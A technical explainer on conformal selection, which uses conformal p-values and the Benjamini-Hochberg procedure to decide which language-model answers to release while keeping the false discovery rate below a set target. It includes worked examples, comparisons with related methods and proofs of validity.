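# Conformal selection with false discovery rate control for language-model answers

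## Releasing only the answers that can be trusted

Conformal selection is a statistical method for deciding which of a model's predictions to act on. With a language model, the predictions are answers to questions. The method uses a set of answers that people or an automatic rule have already graded to choose which new, ungraded answers to release. The user sets a limit in advance on the share of released answers that can be wrong, such as 10%, and the method keeps the expected share at or below that limit.

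The method grew out of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that bound the error in any predictive model's output without assuming anything about how the model works. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced the selection procedure for tasks such as shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied it to language models that answer questions and to a model that writes reports on chest X-rays.

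The question-answering tests used batches of 500 new questions. Suppose a model gets 400 answers right and 100 wrong in one batch, all in the same fluent style. A user who relies on every answer will be misled one time in five, but checking them all would save no work. The system can instead abstain on some questions, withholding its answers and usually passing those questions to a person, and release the rest. It is hard to know which answers to withhold when nobody has graded any of the 500.

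### Scores, tests and error rates

The system first needs a confidence score that it can compute without the reference answer. The score is higher when the answer looks more likely to be right. It may be based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true, or on how well repeated answers to the same question agree. In one run on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Gui and colleagues recorded a score of 0.938 when the model correctly named the Undertones as Feargal Sharkey's band. The score was 0.083 when the model wrongly credited de Havilland with two Handley Page aircraft.

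Such a score ranks answers, but a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right. The cutoff therefore has to come from a calibration set of n questions with graded model answers. An alignment criterion, a rule that compares each answer with a reference, labels each one "acceptable" or "wrong". If 50 calibration answers score above 0.7 and two of them are wrong, this suggests an error rate of about 4% among new answers scoring above 0.7. A different sample of questions could have produced six wrong answers instead of two, and a guarantee has to account for that variation.

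The method also assumes that the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Drawing all of them at random from one pool is sufficient. They don't have to be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of two exchangeable but dependent variables that each equal 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the variables depend on each other, since they differ three times out of four.

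If 99 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore the highest with probability 1/100 and among the top five with probability 5/100, whatever the shape of the distribution. This argument fails if the calibration questions are about pop music and the new ones are about drug doses, because the scores can no longer be assumed exchangeable.

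Ranks can be used to test hypotheses. A test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the evidence might refute. Here, the null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong. A small p-value means that the evidence fits this claim poorly. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. Suppose 99 answers are known to be wrong, and a new answer scores higher than all but three of them. A wrong answer exchangeable with those 99 would rank in the top four out of 100 with probability 4/100, so the p-value is 0.04. This is fairly strong evidence that the new answer is acceptable. Conformal selection uses a similar count, the conformal p-value, which works with a calibration set that contains both acceptable and wrong answers.

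Testing each answer's p-value against a fixed cutoff does not control the share of released answers that are wrong. A test that lets through 5% of wrong answers will pass about five of the 100 in the example. If 195 acceptable answers also pass, 2.5% of the released answers are wrong, but if only ten do, a third are wrong. The selection method therefore needs to control this share, which statisticians describe with two closely related measures.

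The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of wrong answers among those released in one batch, counted as zero when the system releases none. With 200 released answers, 12 of them wrong, it is 6%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over the random draw of both the calibration set and the batch. If four equally likely draws give FDPs of 2%, 6%, 8% and 16%, the FDR is 8%. A procedure with that record meets a 10% target even though one batch in four overshoots it, a limitation that anyone with a single batch to process should keep in mind. (Selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given its release, is a near neighbour of the FDR but a different quantity.)

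A system can achieve an FDR of zero by releasing nothing, so it also needs to be judged on power, the expected share of the acceptable answers that it releases. In the example, 188 of the 200 released answers are acceptable, and the batch contains 400 acceptable answers, so the system releases 47% of them. Gui and colleagues enforce the FDR target strictly and then seek as much power as it allows, because releasing a bad output can do grave harm in fields such as medicine. They measure power as a share of the acceptable answers rather than of the whole batch, because a weak model should have few answers released.

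### Three kinds of guarantee

Standard conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers for each question rather than selecting which answers to release. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, a property called coverage, where α is an error level that the user picks. With ten possible labels, the procedure can examine each in turn, but free text has no such list. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, which give the user quite different kinds of output.

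In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) still return a set of answers, which they build by drawing from the model one answer at a time. Their procedure discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set, and it stops once a confidence measure for the whole set is high enough. The thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence are chosen using the calibration set. For each candidate combination of thresholds, the procedure counts how often the resulting set contains no acceptable answer, and a statistical test rules out combinations whose true failure rate might exceed the user's tolerance ε. From the remaining combinations, it picks one that gives small sets and few wasted draws. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set (they used δ = 0.05), the chosen thresholds ensure that the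 set for a new question contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε.

In their toy calculation, every draw is right with probability p, independently of the others, so k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.4 and a tolerance of 10%, five draws are needed, since four all fail with probability 0.13 and five with probability 0.08. The user then receives five answers, of which two are right on average, and must still work out which are right. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantee gives a user little information about the individual responses, and they add a second step that picks out single sentences likely to be correct.

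Gui and colleagues checked how much this matters by running the set procedure on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta. When the question was what tennis players call losing two sets 6-0, the set contained only the correct answer, "bagel". When it was the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the correct answer, "chicken ranch", along with "miss monas", "miss mona's" and "miss monas bordello". More than 40% of the sets contained four or more distinct answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set.

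These figures probably overstate the confusion somewhat, because three of the four brothel entries are versions of one name, so counting distinct strings overcounts the rival answers. The size of the sets also depends on the model. In the toy calculation, a model that is right nine times in ten needs only one draw to meet the same tolerance. But the objection still applies to a better model, because the sets stay large on questions that are hard for the model, where the user most needs help choosing. Researchers continue to work on such sets despite this objection. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), for example, again takes "at least one correct answer" as the goal.

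A different approach, conformal factuality, returns one answer but makes it vaguer until it can be trusted, because a less specific statement is harder to get wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into sub-claims and give each a confidence score. For example, they split an answer about Abraham Lincoln into his birthplace, his notable job and what he was best known for. For each calibration question, the method records the highest score given to any false sub-claim. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. The method then removes every sub-claim in a new answer that doesn't clear the threshold and merges the rest.

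The proof uses the rank argument again. By exchangeability, the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 90/100, and whenever it does, every claim that passes the filter is true. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on outputs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on the factuality benchmark FActScore, from 78% to 93% on the question set NaturalQuestions, and from 75% to 95% on the mathematics set MATH, while keeping most of the sub-claims.

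The guarantee does not ensure that the remaining answer is useful, though. The threshold can be so high that the filtered answer is uninformative or empty, and an empty answer counts as correct. In reasoning, deleting one step may also leave the steps that depend on it unsupported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later variant, coherent factuality, which requires the retained steps to remain logically consistent in order. This variant requires knowing the true dependencies between steps, which may be unknown in practice.

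In selection, the model gives one answer to each question, and the system either releases it unchanged or withholds it. Older work on selective prediction makes the same choice, but *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that its thresholds generally lack any control of the error rate among accepted answers that holds for every data distribution. Conformal selection provides this control by bounding the FDR. In Gui and colleagues' X-ray application, doctors receive the released reports unaltered, and human experts can take over the scans whose reports the system withholds.

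On a hard question, Conformal Language Modeling gives the user a long list of answers, conformal factuality gives an answer with little detail, and conformal selection withholds the answer entirely. Which of these is tolerable depends on the job. A researcher looking for leads may be glad of the list, but a hospital that wants to clear part of its queue without reading every report needs selection.

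### Why coverage does not protect a selection

The first two guarantees do not imply the third. Coverage is an average over all questions, and the questions whose answers a system releases are not a random sample of them. If a system computes prediction sets or filtered answers with 90% coverage and releases only the ones that look confident, fewer than 90% of those may be right.

Suppose conformal factuality filters 500 answers, each consisting of a single claim, and removes the claim from 400 of them. Those 400 empty answers cannot be wrong. The 10% error allowance applies to all 500 answers, so it permits 50 wrong answers on average, all of them among the 100 that still contain a claim. Half of the answers the user reads may therefore be false, even though coverage is still 90%.

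Jin and Candès demonstrated the effect on real drug discovery data. Their dataset records whether each of 41,127 compounds is active against HIV, and only about 3% are. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, calibrated on another 20% and tested on the rest, repeating the random split 100 times. For each test compound they built a conformal prediction set, which in practice contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive". The naive rule shortlists every compound whose set contains only "active".

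Coverage almost exactly matched its target at every level. But at 90% coverage, about 80% of the selected compounds were false leads, and at 99% coverage, more than 35% still were.

By a rough calculation, even a better network could not have made the 90% shortlist reliable. The test portion holds about 8,200 compounds, of which roughly 250 are active. The set "active or inactive" is always correct, so every error must be an inactive compound with the set "active". Coverage of almost exactly 90% implies about 820 such errors, all of them on the shortlist. Even if the shortlist also included every active compound, about three quarters of it would be false leads. At 99% coverage there would be about 82 errors, and more than a fifth of the list would be false leads at best.

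This case is extreme because active compounds are rare. A language model that answers 80% of its questions correctly starts from a much better position, but the gap remains. In a batch of 500, errors at the full 10% allowance would put 50 wrong answers among the releases. If 200 acceptable answers were released with them, 20% of the released answers would be wrong, the same share as in the entire batch. On questions that the model mostly fails, the share of wrong releases would move closer to that of the HIV screen.

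Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, trace the failure to a loss of exchangeability. Before selection, a new compound is exchangeable with the calibration compounds. Once a rule has selected it for its high score, it no longer is, and comparing it with all of them understates the risk. They instead compare it only with the calibration compounds that would have led to the same selection had they been in its place. This restores valid coverage for units that a rule has already selected, but it does not make the selection. Someone who wants a shortlist with few false leads needs a selection rule that itself controls the error.

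The Bonferroni correction is a crude way to control the FDR. It divides the error target by the number of candidates, so with 500 answers and a target of 10%, each answer would have to pass a test at level 0.0002. The smallest p-value that n calibration answers can produce is 1/(n + 1), so no answer could pass with fewer than 4,999 calibration answers. The correction bounds the FDR by bounding the chance of releasing even one wrong answer, which is far stricter than limiting the share of released answers that are wrong. In the comparison by Jin and Candès, it had much lower power than their own procedure.

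That procedure combines conformal p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which turns a list of p-values into a selection with a bounded FDR. On the HIV data with this network, a target of 10% gave a realised FDR of about 9.6%, but the shortlist shrank to about 26 compounds and captured only about 8% of the active ones. At a target of 50%, the shortlist grew to about 240 compounds and captured 41% of the active ones, with a realised FDR just under 50%.

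## From a confidence score to a conformal p-value

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule needs a p-value for every new answer, which requires a precise definition of the null hypothesis that the answer is wrong. Gui and colleagues give each answer an alignment score based on a comparison with the reference, and count the answer as wrong if the score is at or below a cutoff c. In their question-answering experiments, the score is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is 0.

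### A hypothesis about a random outcome

Most textbook hypotheses concern a fixed parameter. In a drug trial, for example, researchers might test the claim that a drug has no average effect on blood pressure. Repeating the trial with other patients would change the data but not whether the claim is true.

The truth of the hypothesis "answer 17 in this batch is wrong" is random, because another batch would have a different question 17, and the model might get it right. The number of true null hypotheses in the batch is therefore random too. Jin and Candès, who framed selection this way, contrast it with earlier work that used conformal p-values to detect outliers. In outlier detection, the analyst observes each new data point in full and tests whether it follows the same distribution as the calibration data, so which hypotheses are true is fixed. In selection, the hypothesis is about the grade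 of the model's answer, and the analyst sees the question and the answer but not the grade.

Any long-run guarantee has to account for variation in which answers are wrong. The FDR, as Zhu and Simeone define it in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026), averages over batches in which different answers are wrong. The guarantee for a single p-value likewise averages over both whether the answer is wrong and its score.

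### Counting the wrong answers that score as high

With n graded calibration answers, the conformal p-value of a new answer is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers, 80 acceptable and 19 wrong, and a new answer has a confidence score of 0.83. Sixty calibration answers score 0.83 or more, and eight of them are wrong. The 52 acceptable ones don't count toward the numerator, so the p-value is (1 + 8)/(99 + 1) = 0.09.

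Only the order of the scores matters. If the system squared every score, 0.83 would become about 0.69, but the same eight wrong answers would still score at least as high and the p-value would still be 0.09. The score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, or even lie between 0 and 1. If the score ranks answers badly, the p-value is still valid, but few acceptable answers receive small p-values, so the system releases few answers.

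The denominator includes all 100 answers, although the numerator counts only wrong ones. Comparing the new answer with the 19 wrong ones alone would give 9/20 = 0.45. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (Lee, Barber and colleagues, 2026) calls the larger denominator "seemingly inflated" but confirms that using it gives a proper p-value for a random hypothesis. The proof below shows why all 100 answers belong in the denominator.

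### The clipped score

The proof uses a nonconformity score V, which combines an answer's confidence score with its grade. Jin and Candès require only that V never falls when the grade rises. A simple choice is the grade minus the confidence score. Since a new answer has no grade yet, the procedure uses the cutoff c instead. The p-value is based on the number of calibration answers whose V is at or below that of the new answer.

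This simple choice can count calibration answers against a candidate when they shouldn't count. Suppose the grade is a similarity to the reference between 0 and 1, an answer is acceptable above 0.5, and the confidence score is a prediction of the similarity. A new answer with a prediction of 0.8 gets V = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A calibration answer with a similarity of 0.55 and a prediction of 0.9 has V = 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, so it counts against the new answer even though it is acceptable. A wrong calibration answer with a similarity of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.6 has V = 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so it also counts, even though its prediction is lower than the new answer's. Both make the p-value larger than it needs to be.

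The clipped score avoids this. It equals −s for a wrong answer with confidence score s, and M − s for an acceptable one, where M is a constant at least twice as large as any confidence score in absolute value. If confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, M = 2 is enough, and V then lies between −1 and 0 for wrong answers and between 1 and 2 for acceptable ones. The new answer, treated as wrong, gets V = −0.8. The only calibration answers at or below that value are wrong ones with a confidence score of 0.8 or more, which are the answers counted in the formula above.

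Jin and Ren prove that counting only these wrong answers never gives a larger p-value than the general count based on the same score. The two p-values are equal when the score is clipped. Jin and Candès recommend clipping because it lets the procedure use its whole error allowance, which should raise power, and their simulations supported this.

### Why the p-value is valid

The p-value is valid in the sense that, for any level t, the probability that a new answer is wrong and has p ≤ t is at most t. Jin and Candès's argument has three steps, which are easiest to follow with the 99 calibration answers and the clipped score.

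First, suppose someone graded the new answer too, so that all 100 answers had a true value of V. Because the answers are exchangeable, and assuming no ties, the new answer's V is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (the lowest) to 100. Dividing the rank by 100 gives an ideal p-value, p*, which is at or below t with probability at most t. In practice, nobody can compute p* because it depends on the missing grade.

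Second, p* can differ from p, the p-value that the system can compute. The new answer with a confidence score of 0.83 has p = 0.09. If the answer is wrong, its true V is −0.83, which ranks ninth, so p* is also 0.09. If it is acceptable, its true V is 2 − 0.83 = 1.17. All 19 wrong calibration answers and the 52 acceptable ones scoring at least 0.83 then rank below it, so p* = 72/100. Here p is much smaller than p*, but this does no harm because releasing an acceptable answer is not an error.

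With another monotone score, p can be larger than p* when the answer is wrong, but not smaller. A wrong answer's true grade is at or below the cutoff, so its true V is at or below the V computed with the cutoff inserted. At least as many calibration answers therefore lie at or below the inserted value as at or below the true V, so p is at least p*.

Third, we combine the two facts. If the new answer is wrong and p ≤ t, then p* ≤ t as well. The probability that the new answer is wrong and p ≤ t is therefore at most the probability that p* ≤ t, which is at most t.

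Jin and Ren give a shorter proof that explains the denominator. An answer is "bad" if it is wrong and at most nine wrong answers, itself included, score at least as high. At most nine of the 100 answers can be bad, however many are wrong. By exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it is bad with probability at most 9/100. It is bad exactly when it is wrong and has p ≤ 0.09. The denominator counts all 100 answers because the new answer could have been any of them, including the acceptable ones.

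Both arguments hold only if the scoring rule and the cutoff apply in the same way to calibration answers and new ones. If a developer trained the confidence score on the calibration answers, it might separate right from wrong better on those answers than on new ones. Gui and colleagues therefore split their graded questions at random, train the score on one part and calibrate on the other. Jin and Candès add that the cutoff c should not depend on the calibration data either.

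### A weaker promise than usual

The conformal p-value gives a joint guarantee that at most 5% of all answers are both wrong and have p ≤ 0.05. This is weaker than the conditional guarantee of an ordinary p-value, under which at most 5% of wrong answers would have p ≤ 0.05.

Jin and Candès illustrate the gap with a Gaussian example. Let X and ε be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be Y = −X + ε. The null hypothesis, Y ≤ 0, is true half the time. With a very large calibration set, let the p-value be Φ(−X), the probability that another unit has a larger X. It is at most 0.05 when X is at least 1.645.

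The null hypothesis Y ≤ 0 is true exactly when ε ≤ X, which means X is the larger of two independent normal draws. The larger draw is below 1.645 with probability 0.95², so it is at least 1.645 with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The test at the 5% level therefore rejects a true null hypothesis almost 10% of the time. The joint guarantee still holds, because the null hypothesis is true with probability 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.0975 is just under 0.05.

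The example contains a slip that does not affect the conclusion. Jin and Candès give the nonconformity score as y − x, both in the paper and in the journal version. With that score, the p-value would be Φ(−X/√5), which is 0.05 or below for only about 2 in 10,000 null units. The score −x ignores the outcome but still meets their monotonicity condition, and it gives the p-value Φ(−X) and the excess they report.

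The ranking in this example is also backwards, because units with a large X look the most promising but are less likely to have a good outcome. The excess does not depend on how well the score ranks the answers. With the clipped score, the probability that a wrong answer has p ≤ t is about t divided by the share of answers that are wrong. In the Gaussian example, this is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10.

The calibration set with 19 wrong answers gives a larger excess. A wrong new answer has p ≤ 0.05 if it ranks among the top five of the 20 wrong answers, which happens with probability 5/20, or 25%. In a batch of 500 with 100 wrong answers, a fixed cutoff of 0.05 would let through about 25 of the wrong ones, or 5% of the batch, which the joint guarantee allows.

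*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) gives the exact relation. If K of the n calibration answers are wrong, the conformal p-value equals (K + 1)/(n + 1) times the p-value obtained by ranking the new answer among the wrong ones only. In the example, 20/100 × 9/20 = 9/100. The p-value based only on wrong answers does satisfy the conditional guarantee, but here it is five times as large as the conformal p-value.

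This difference matters to someone who wants to limit the chance that any given wrong answer is released. FDR control relies on the joint statement, which limits the expected number of wrong answers with p ≤ t to t times the batch size. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares that limit with the number of answers released.

### Not the probability of an error

A p-value of 0.09 estimates the share of all answers that are both wrong and score at least 0.83. It does not mean that the answer has a 9% chance of being wrong. Of the 60 calibration answers that score at least 0.83, eight are wrong, an error rate of about 13%. This rate differs from the p-value because its denominator includes only the high-scoring answers.

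This particular answer's chance of being wrong may be even higher than 13%, because its score is at the bottom of the high-scoring group. If five of the eight wrong answers were among the ten with scores closest to 0.83, the error rate near that score would be 50%, but the p-value would still be 0.09.

The p-value also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong overall. If only two of the 99 calibration answers were wrong, every new answer would have a p-value of at most 3/100, including the one with the lowest confidence score in the batch. A small p-value would then reflect an easy set of questions and may give no information about the answer itself. When the questions are hard, an answer with a small p-value can still be more likely wrong than right.

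The HIV screen is an example of the second case. Jin and Candès show that, ties aside, the p-value is the smallest error level at which a one-sided conformal prediction set excludes the unwanted outcome. The naive shortlist at 90% coverage therefore consisted of every compound with p ≤ 0.10. About 80% of those compounds were false leads.

Jin and Candès also describe the p-value as giving "confidence of at least" 1 − p that the outcome is good. That wording is easy to misread, because the confidence is the coverage of a prediction set averaged over all candidates and does not apply to the group of candidates with small p-values.

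A language model can also directly estimate the probability that its answer is correct, but this estimate may be badly off. Gui and colleagues tested this on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about given passages. They showed the model its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They then treated this probability as the real chance of being right and released every answer for which it was at least 1 − α. This rule failed to control the FDR at any target they tried, and it had lower power than conformal selection.

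### Ties and the smallest possible value

Many confidence scores produce ties. For example, if the score is the share of 20 repeated answers that agree with the one given, it can take only about 20 values, so among hundreds of questions many will have the same score. The formula treats a tied wrong answer as if it had scored higher than the new one, which keeps the p-value valid but makes it larger.

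If five of the eight wrong answers in the example score above 0.83 and three score exactly 0.83, the formula gives a p-value of 0.09. Jin and Candès instead use a randomised version, which adds the five higher-scoring answers to a random fraction U of the four tied ones (the three wrong answers and the new answer itself). The p-value becomes (5 + 4U)/100, where U is uniform between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.09. Gui and colleagues, whose proof of FDR control assumes no ties, suggest adding a little random noise to the scores. In the example, this puts the new answer at a random place among the four, with a p-value of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 or 0.09. Jin and Ren prove the joint guarantee for both the plain and the randomised p-value. Randomising means that two runs on the same data can release different answers, which may be hard to explain to a user whose answer the system withheld.

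A new answer that scores above every wrong calibration answer gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers. With 99 calibration answers this is 0.01, no matter how far the new answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. When the calibration set is small, this minimum is too large to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

The added one in the numerator, which Choi explains as the new answer counting itself, prevents a p-value of zero. Without it, any new answer that scored above all the wrong calibration answers would get p = 0, implying that it was certainly correct. But as long as the model makes at least a few mistakes, the new answer has a probability of almost 1/100 of being the highest-scoring wrong answer among the 100, so a p-value of zero would be misleading about once in 100 questions.

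The randomised version can go below the floor of 0.01. For an answer that scores above every wrong calibration answer, it equals U/100, which might be 0.002. This reduction comes entirely from the random draw, so it adds no evidence about the answer. Only more calibration answers can give finer p-values that reflect evidence. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs them less than the Bonferroni correction does, because its cutoff rises with the number of answers it releases.

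## Choosing how many answers to release with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A fixed p-value cutoff limits the expected number of wrong answers released to the cutoff times the batch size. The fraction of released answers that are wrong can still be high if few acceptable answers pass the cutoff.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, described in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), sets the cutoff using the number of answers that pass, which can be counted without knowing which answers are wrong. The cutoff is looser when many answers have small p-values and stricter when few do.

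### The rule and a worked example

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes the p-values of m new answers and a target α for the FDR. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m. It then releases the k answers with the smallest p-values. If no k meets this condition, it releases nothing.

The example below has ten new answers, 99 calibration answers and a target of 20%, so the bound rises by 0.02 with each rank. The questions are harder than in the earlier example, which had 19 wrong calibration answers. Here the largest p-value is 0.41, so at least 40 calibration answers are wrong.

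| Rank | p-value | Bound | Within its bound? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | release |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes | release |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | no | release |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes | release |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | yes | release |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.12 | no | withhold |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.14 | no | withhold |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.16 | no | withhold |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | no | withhold |
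| 10 | 0.41 | 0.20 | no | withhold |

Rank five is the largest rank that meets its bound, so the system releases five answers. These include the third answer, although its p-value of 0.07 exceeds the rank-three bound of 0.06. That bound applies only to a release of exactly three answers, so the third answer can still be released as one of five, where the cutoff for every answer is 0.10.

The procedure has to start from the largest p-value and work up the table. Working down the table and stopping at the first "no" would release only two answers.

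### The same rule as a score cutoff

A higher confidence score never gives a larger p-value, so releasing the answers with the smallest p-values means releasing every answer at or above some score. The p-value at that score gives an estimate of how many released answers are wrong. The fifth answer has a p-value of 0.09 because eight of the 99 calibration answers are wrong and score at least as high. At that rate, a batch of ten should contain about 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 wrong answers scoring that high. This cutoff would release five answers, so the estimated FDR is 0.9/5 = 0.18.

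In general, the estimate is m times the p-value of the last answer released, divided by the number released. It is at or below α exactly when that p-value is at or below αk/m, so the two rules make the same comparison. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure releases as many answers as possible while this estimate stays within the target. Gui and colleagues write the rule for language-model answers in terms of a score cutoff t:

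estimated FDR(t) = m/(n + 1) × (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring at least t) / (number of new answers scoring at least t).

The system uses the lowest cutoff at which the estimate is within the target. Deng and Fu (2026) prove in *The Randomized BH* that using this cutoff gives the same selected answers as using the ranked p-values.

Lowering the cutoff can reduce the estimate as well as raise it. In the example, the estimate is 10% for a release of one or two answers, 23% for three, 20% for four, 18% for five and 22% for six. It rises from 10% to 23% because five wrong calibration answers have scores between those of the second and third new answers. It then falls because only one wrong calibration answer scores between the third and fourth new answers, and one between the fourth and fifth, so the number of released answers grows proportionally faster than the estimated number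 of errors.

Because the system tries all ten possible cutoffs and keeps the one that lets it release the most answers, the FDR estimate at the chosen cutoff may be low by luck. A proof of FDR control has to show that the FDR stays within the target despite this search.

### Why the expected share of errors stays within the target

If the system releases R answers, each wrong one among them adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion, so it is at most α if each of the m answers adds at most α/m on average. In the example, each answer may add at most 0.02 on average.

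For any one answer, let R₀ be the number of answers the system would release if that answer's p-value were zero. The system releases the answer exactly when its real p-value is at or below αR₀/m, and in that case it releases R₀ answers in total. If the fourth p-value in the table were zero instead of 0.08, the system would still release five answers. If the sixth were zero instead of 0.13, the system would release six, with a cutoff of 0.12. The real value of 0.13 is above that cutoff, so the system withholds the sixth answer.

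R₀ depends only on the other p-values. Suppose for the moment that they are independent of this answer's grade and p-value. Then, whatever the others are, the joint guarantee applies with αR₀/m as the level. The answer is wrong and released with probability at most αR₀/m, and it adds 1/R₀ when that happens. Its average contribution is at most

(αR₀/m) × (1/R₀) = α/m.

Releasing more answers means using a looser cutoff, which makes an error more likely, but each error is then a proportionally smaller share of the answers released. The two effects cancel because the bound αk/m grows in proportion to k, the number of answers released. Searching over cutoffs preserves false discovery rate control for the same reason.

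Benjamini and Hochberg proved their original theorem for independent p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, so the argument needs repair.

### P-values that share a calibration set

Every new answer is compared with the same n calibration answers. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually few high-scoring wrong answers, the p-values of all the new answers will be too small. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, points out that for independently drawn units the shared calibration set is the only source of dependence between the p-values, because they are independent of each other given the calibration data.

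In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) measured the dependence in outlier detection. In that setting, the calibration set contains only normal points, and a small p-value marks a new point as unusual. With n calibration points, the p-values of any two new normal points have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 1% when n is 99.

Such small correlations add up over a large batch. They multiply the variance of a sum of m p-values by about 1 + m/n, where n is the size of the calibration set, so the variance is four times as large when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. This invalidates Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. At that ratio, with a large calibration set, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm in 20.5% of batches without outliers.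 As the ratio grows, the rate approaches 50%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate because the p-values tend to move in the same direction. The precise condition is positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. A set D of p-value lists is "increasing" if raising any of the p-values in a list in D gives another list in D. The p-values are PRDS on the true null hypotheses if, for every increasing set D and every true null i, the probability that the list of p-values is in D given pᵢ = x never decreases as x increases.

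The lists of p-values for which the procedure releases at most k answers form an increasing set, because raising p-values can never enlarge the release. Under PRDS, a larger p-value for a wrong answer therefore makes a small release more likely, or at least no less likely. Conversely, a wrong answer tends to get a small p-value when the release is large, and a single error is then a small fraction of the answers released.

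The proof uses this directly. Write tₖ for αk/m, and consider a true null hypothesis with p-value p. Its average contribution to the false discovery proportion is the sum over k of P(p ≤ tₖ and R = k)/k. Since P(p ≤ tₖ) is at most αk/m, the contribution is at most α/m times the sum over k of

P(R ≤ k | p ≤ tₖ) − P(R ≤ k − 1 | p ≤ tₖ).

Under PRDS, replacing tₖ with the larger tₖ₊₁ cannot reduce the first probability. The first probability for each k then cancels the second probability for k + 1. Only the final probability remains, which is 1, so the contribution is again at most α/m.

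Benjamini and Yekutieli established this general result in 2001. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are PRDS on the normal points if these points are independent of each other and of the calibration data, and the scores have a continuous distribution. The procedure therefore controls the FDR in outlier detection at α times the share of normal points in the batch.

Without PRDS, a correction from Benjamini and Yekutieli still controls the false discovery rate, but it is much stricter. It works under any dependence and divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten answers, the divisor is about 2.93, so the 20% target becomes 6.8%, and the system in the example would release no answers instead of five.

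Weighted conformal p-values, which adjust for a difference between the calibration and new populations, may not satisfy the condition. Lim constructed a case with 80 calibration points and eight new units in which the procedure has an FDR of 11.4% at a target of 10%.

### A proof that needs only exchangeability

Jin and Candès had to adapt these results to random hypotheses. Their first theorem assumes independent data and relies on PRDS. They replace one answer's p-value with the ideal p*, which uses the answer's true grade, and show that the resulting list satisfies PRDS.

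Jin and Candès's second theorem requires neither independence nor PRDS. It assumes that there are no ties and that, given the scores of the other new answers, each new answer is exchangeable with the n calibration answers. Questions drawn without replacement from a fixed collection meet this condition but are not independent. Their example is a drug library from which researchers pick molecules at random to test.

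The proof examines one new answer at a time. Suppose answer j is wrong and the system releases it. The simple argument fails because the other p-values depend on the calibration set, so R₀ carries some information about how answer j ranks against that set. Jin and Candès remove this information by recomputing the other p-values as if answer j were one more calibration answer with a known grade. Each recomputed p-value drops the 1 added to the numerator and instead counts answer j if it is wrong and scores higher than the answer being tested. The proof can use these p-values even though the system could not compute them without answer j's grade.

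The recomputation does not change the release:

- An answer that scores below j keeps the same p-value, because j takes the place of the added one.
- An answer that scores above j loses the added one, so its p-value falls by 1/(n + 1). It already had a p-value no larger than j's, so the system was releasing it anyway.

If the fourth answer in the table is wrong, for example, the first three p-values fall from 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07 to 0, 0.01 and 0.06. The other p-values don't change, and the system still releases the same five answers.

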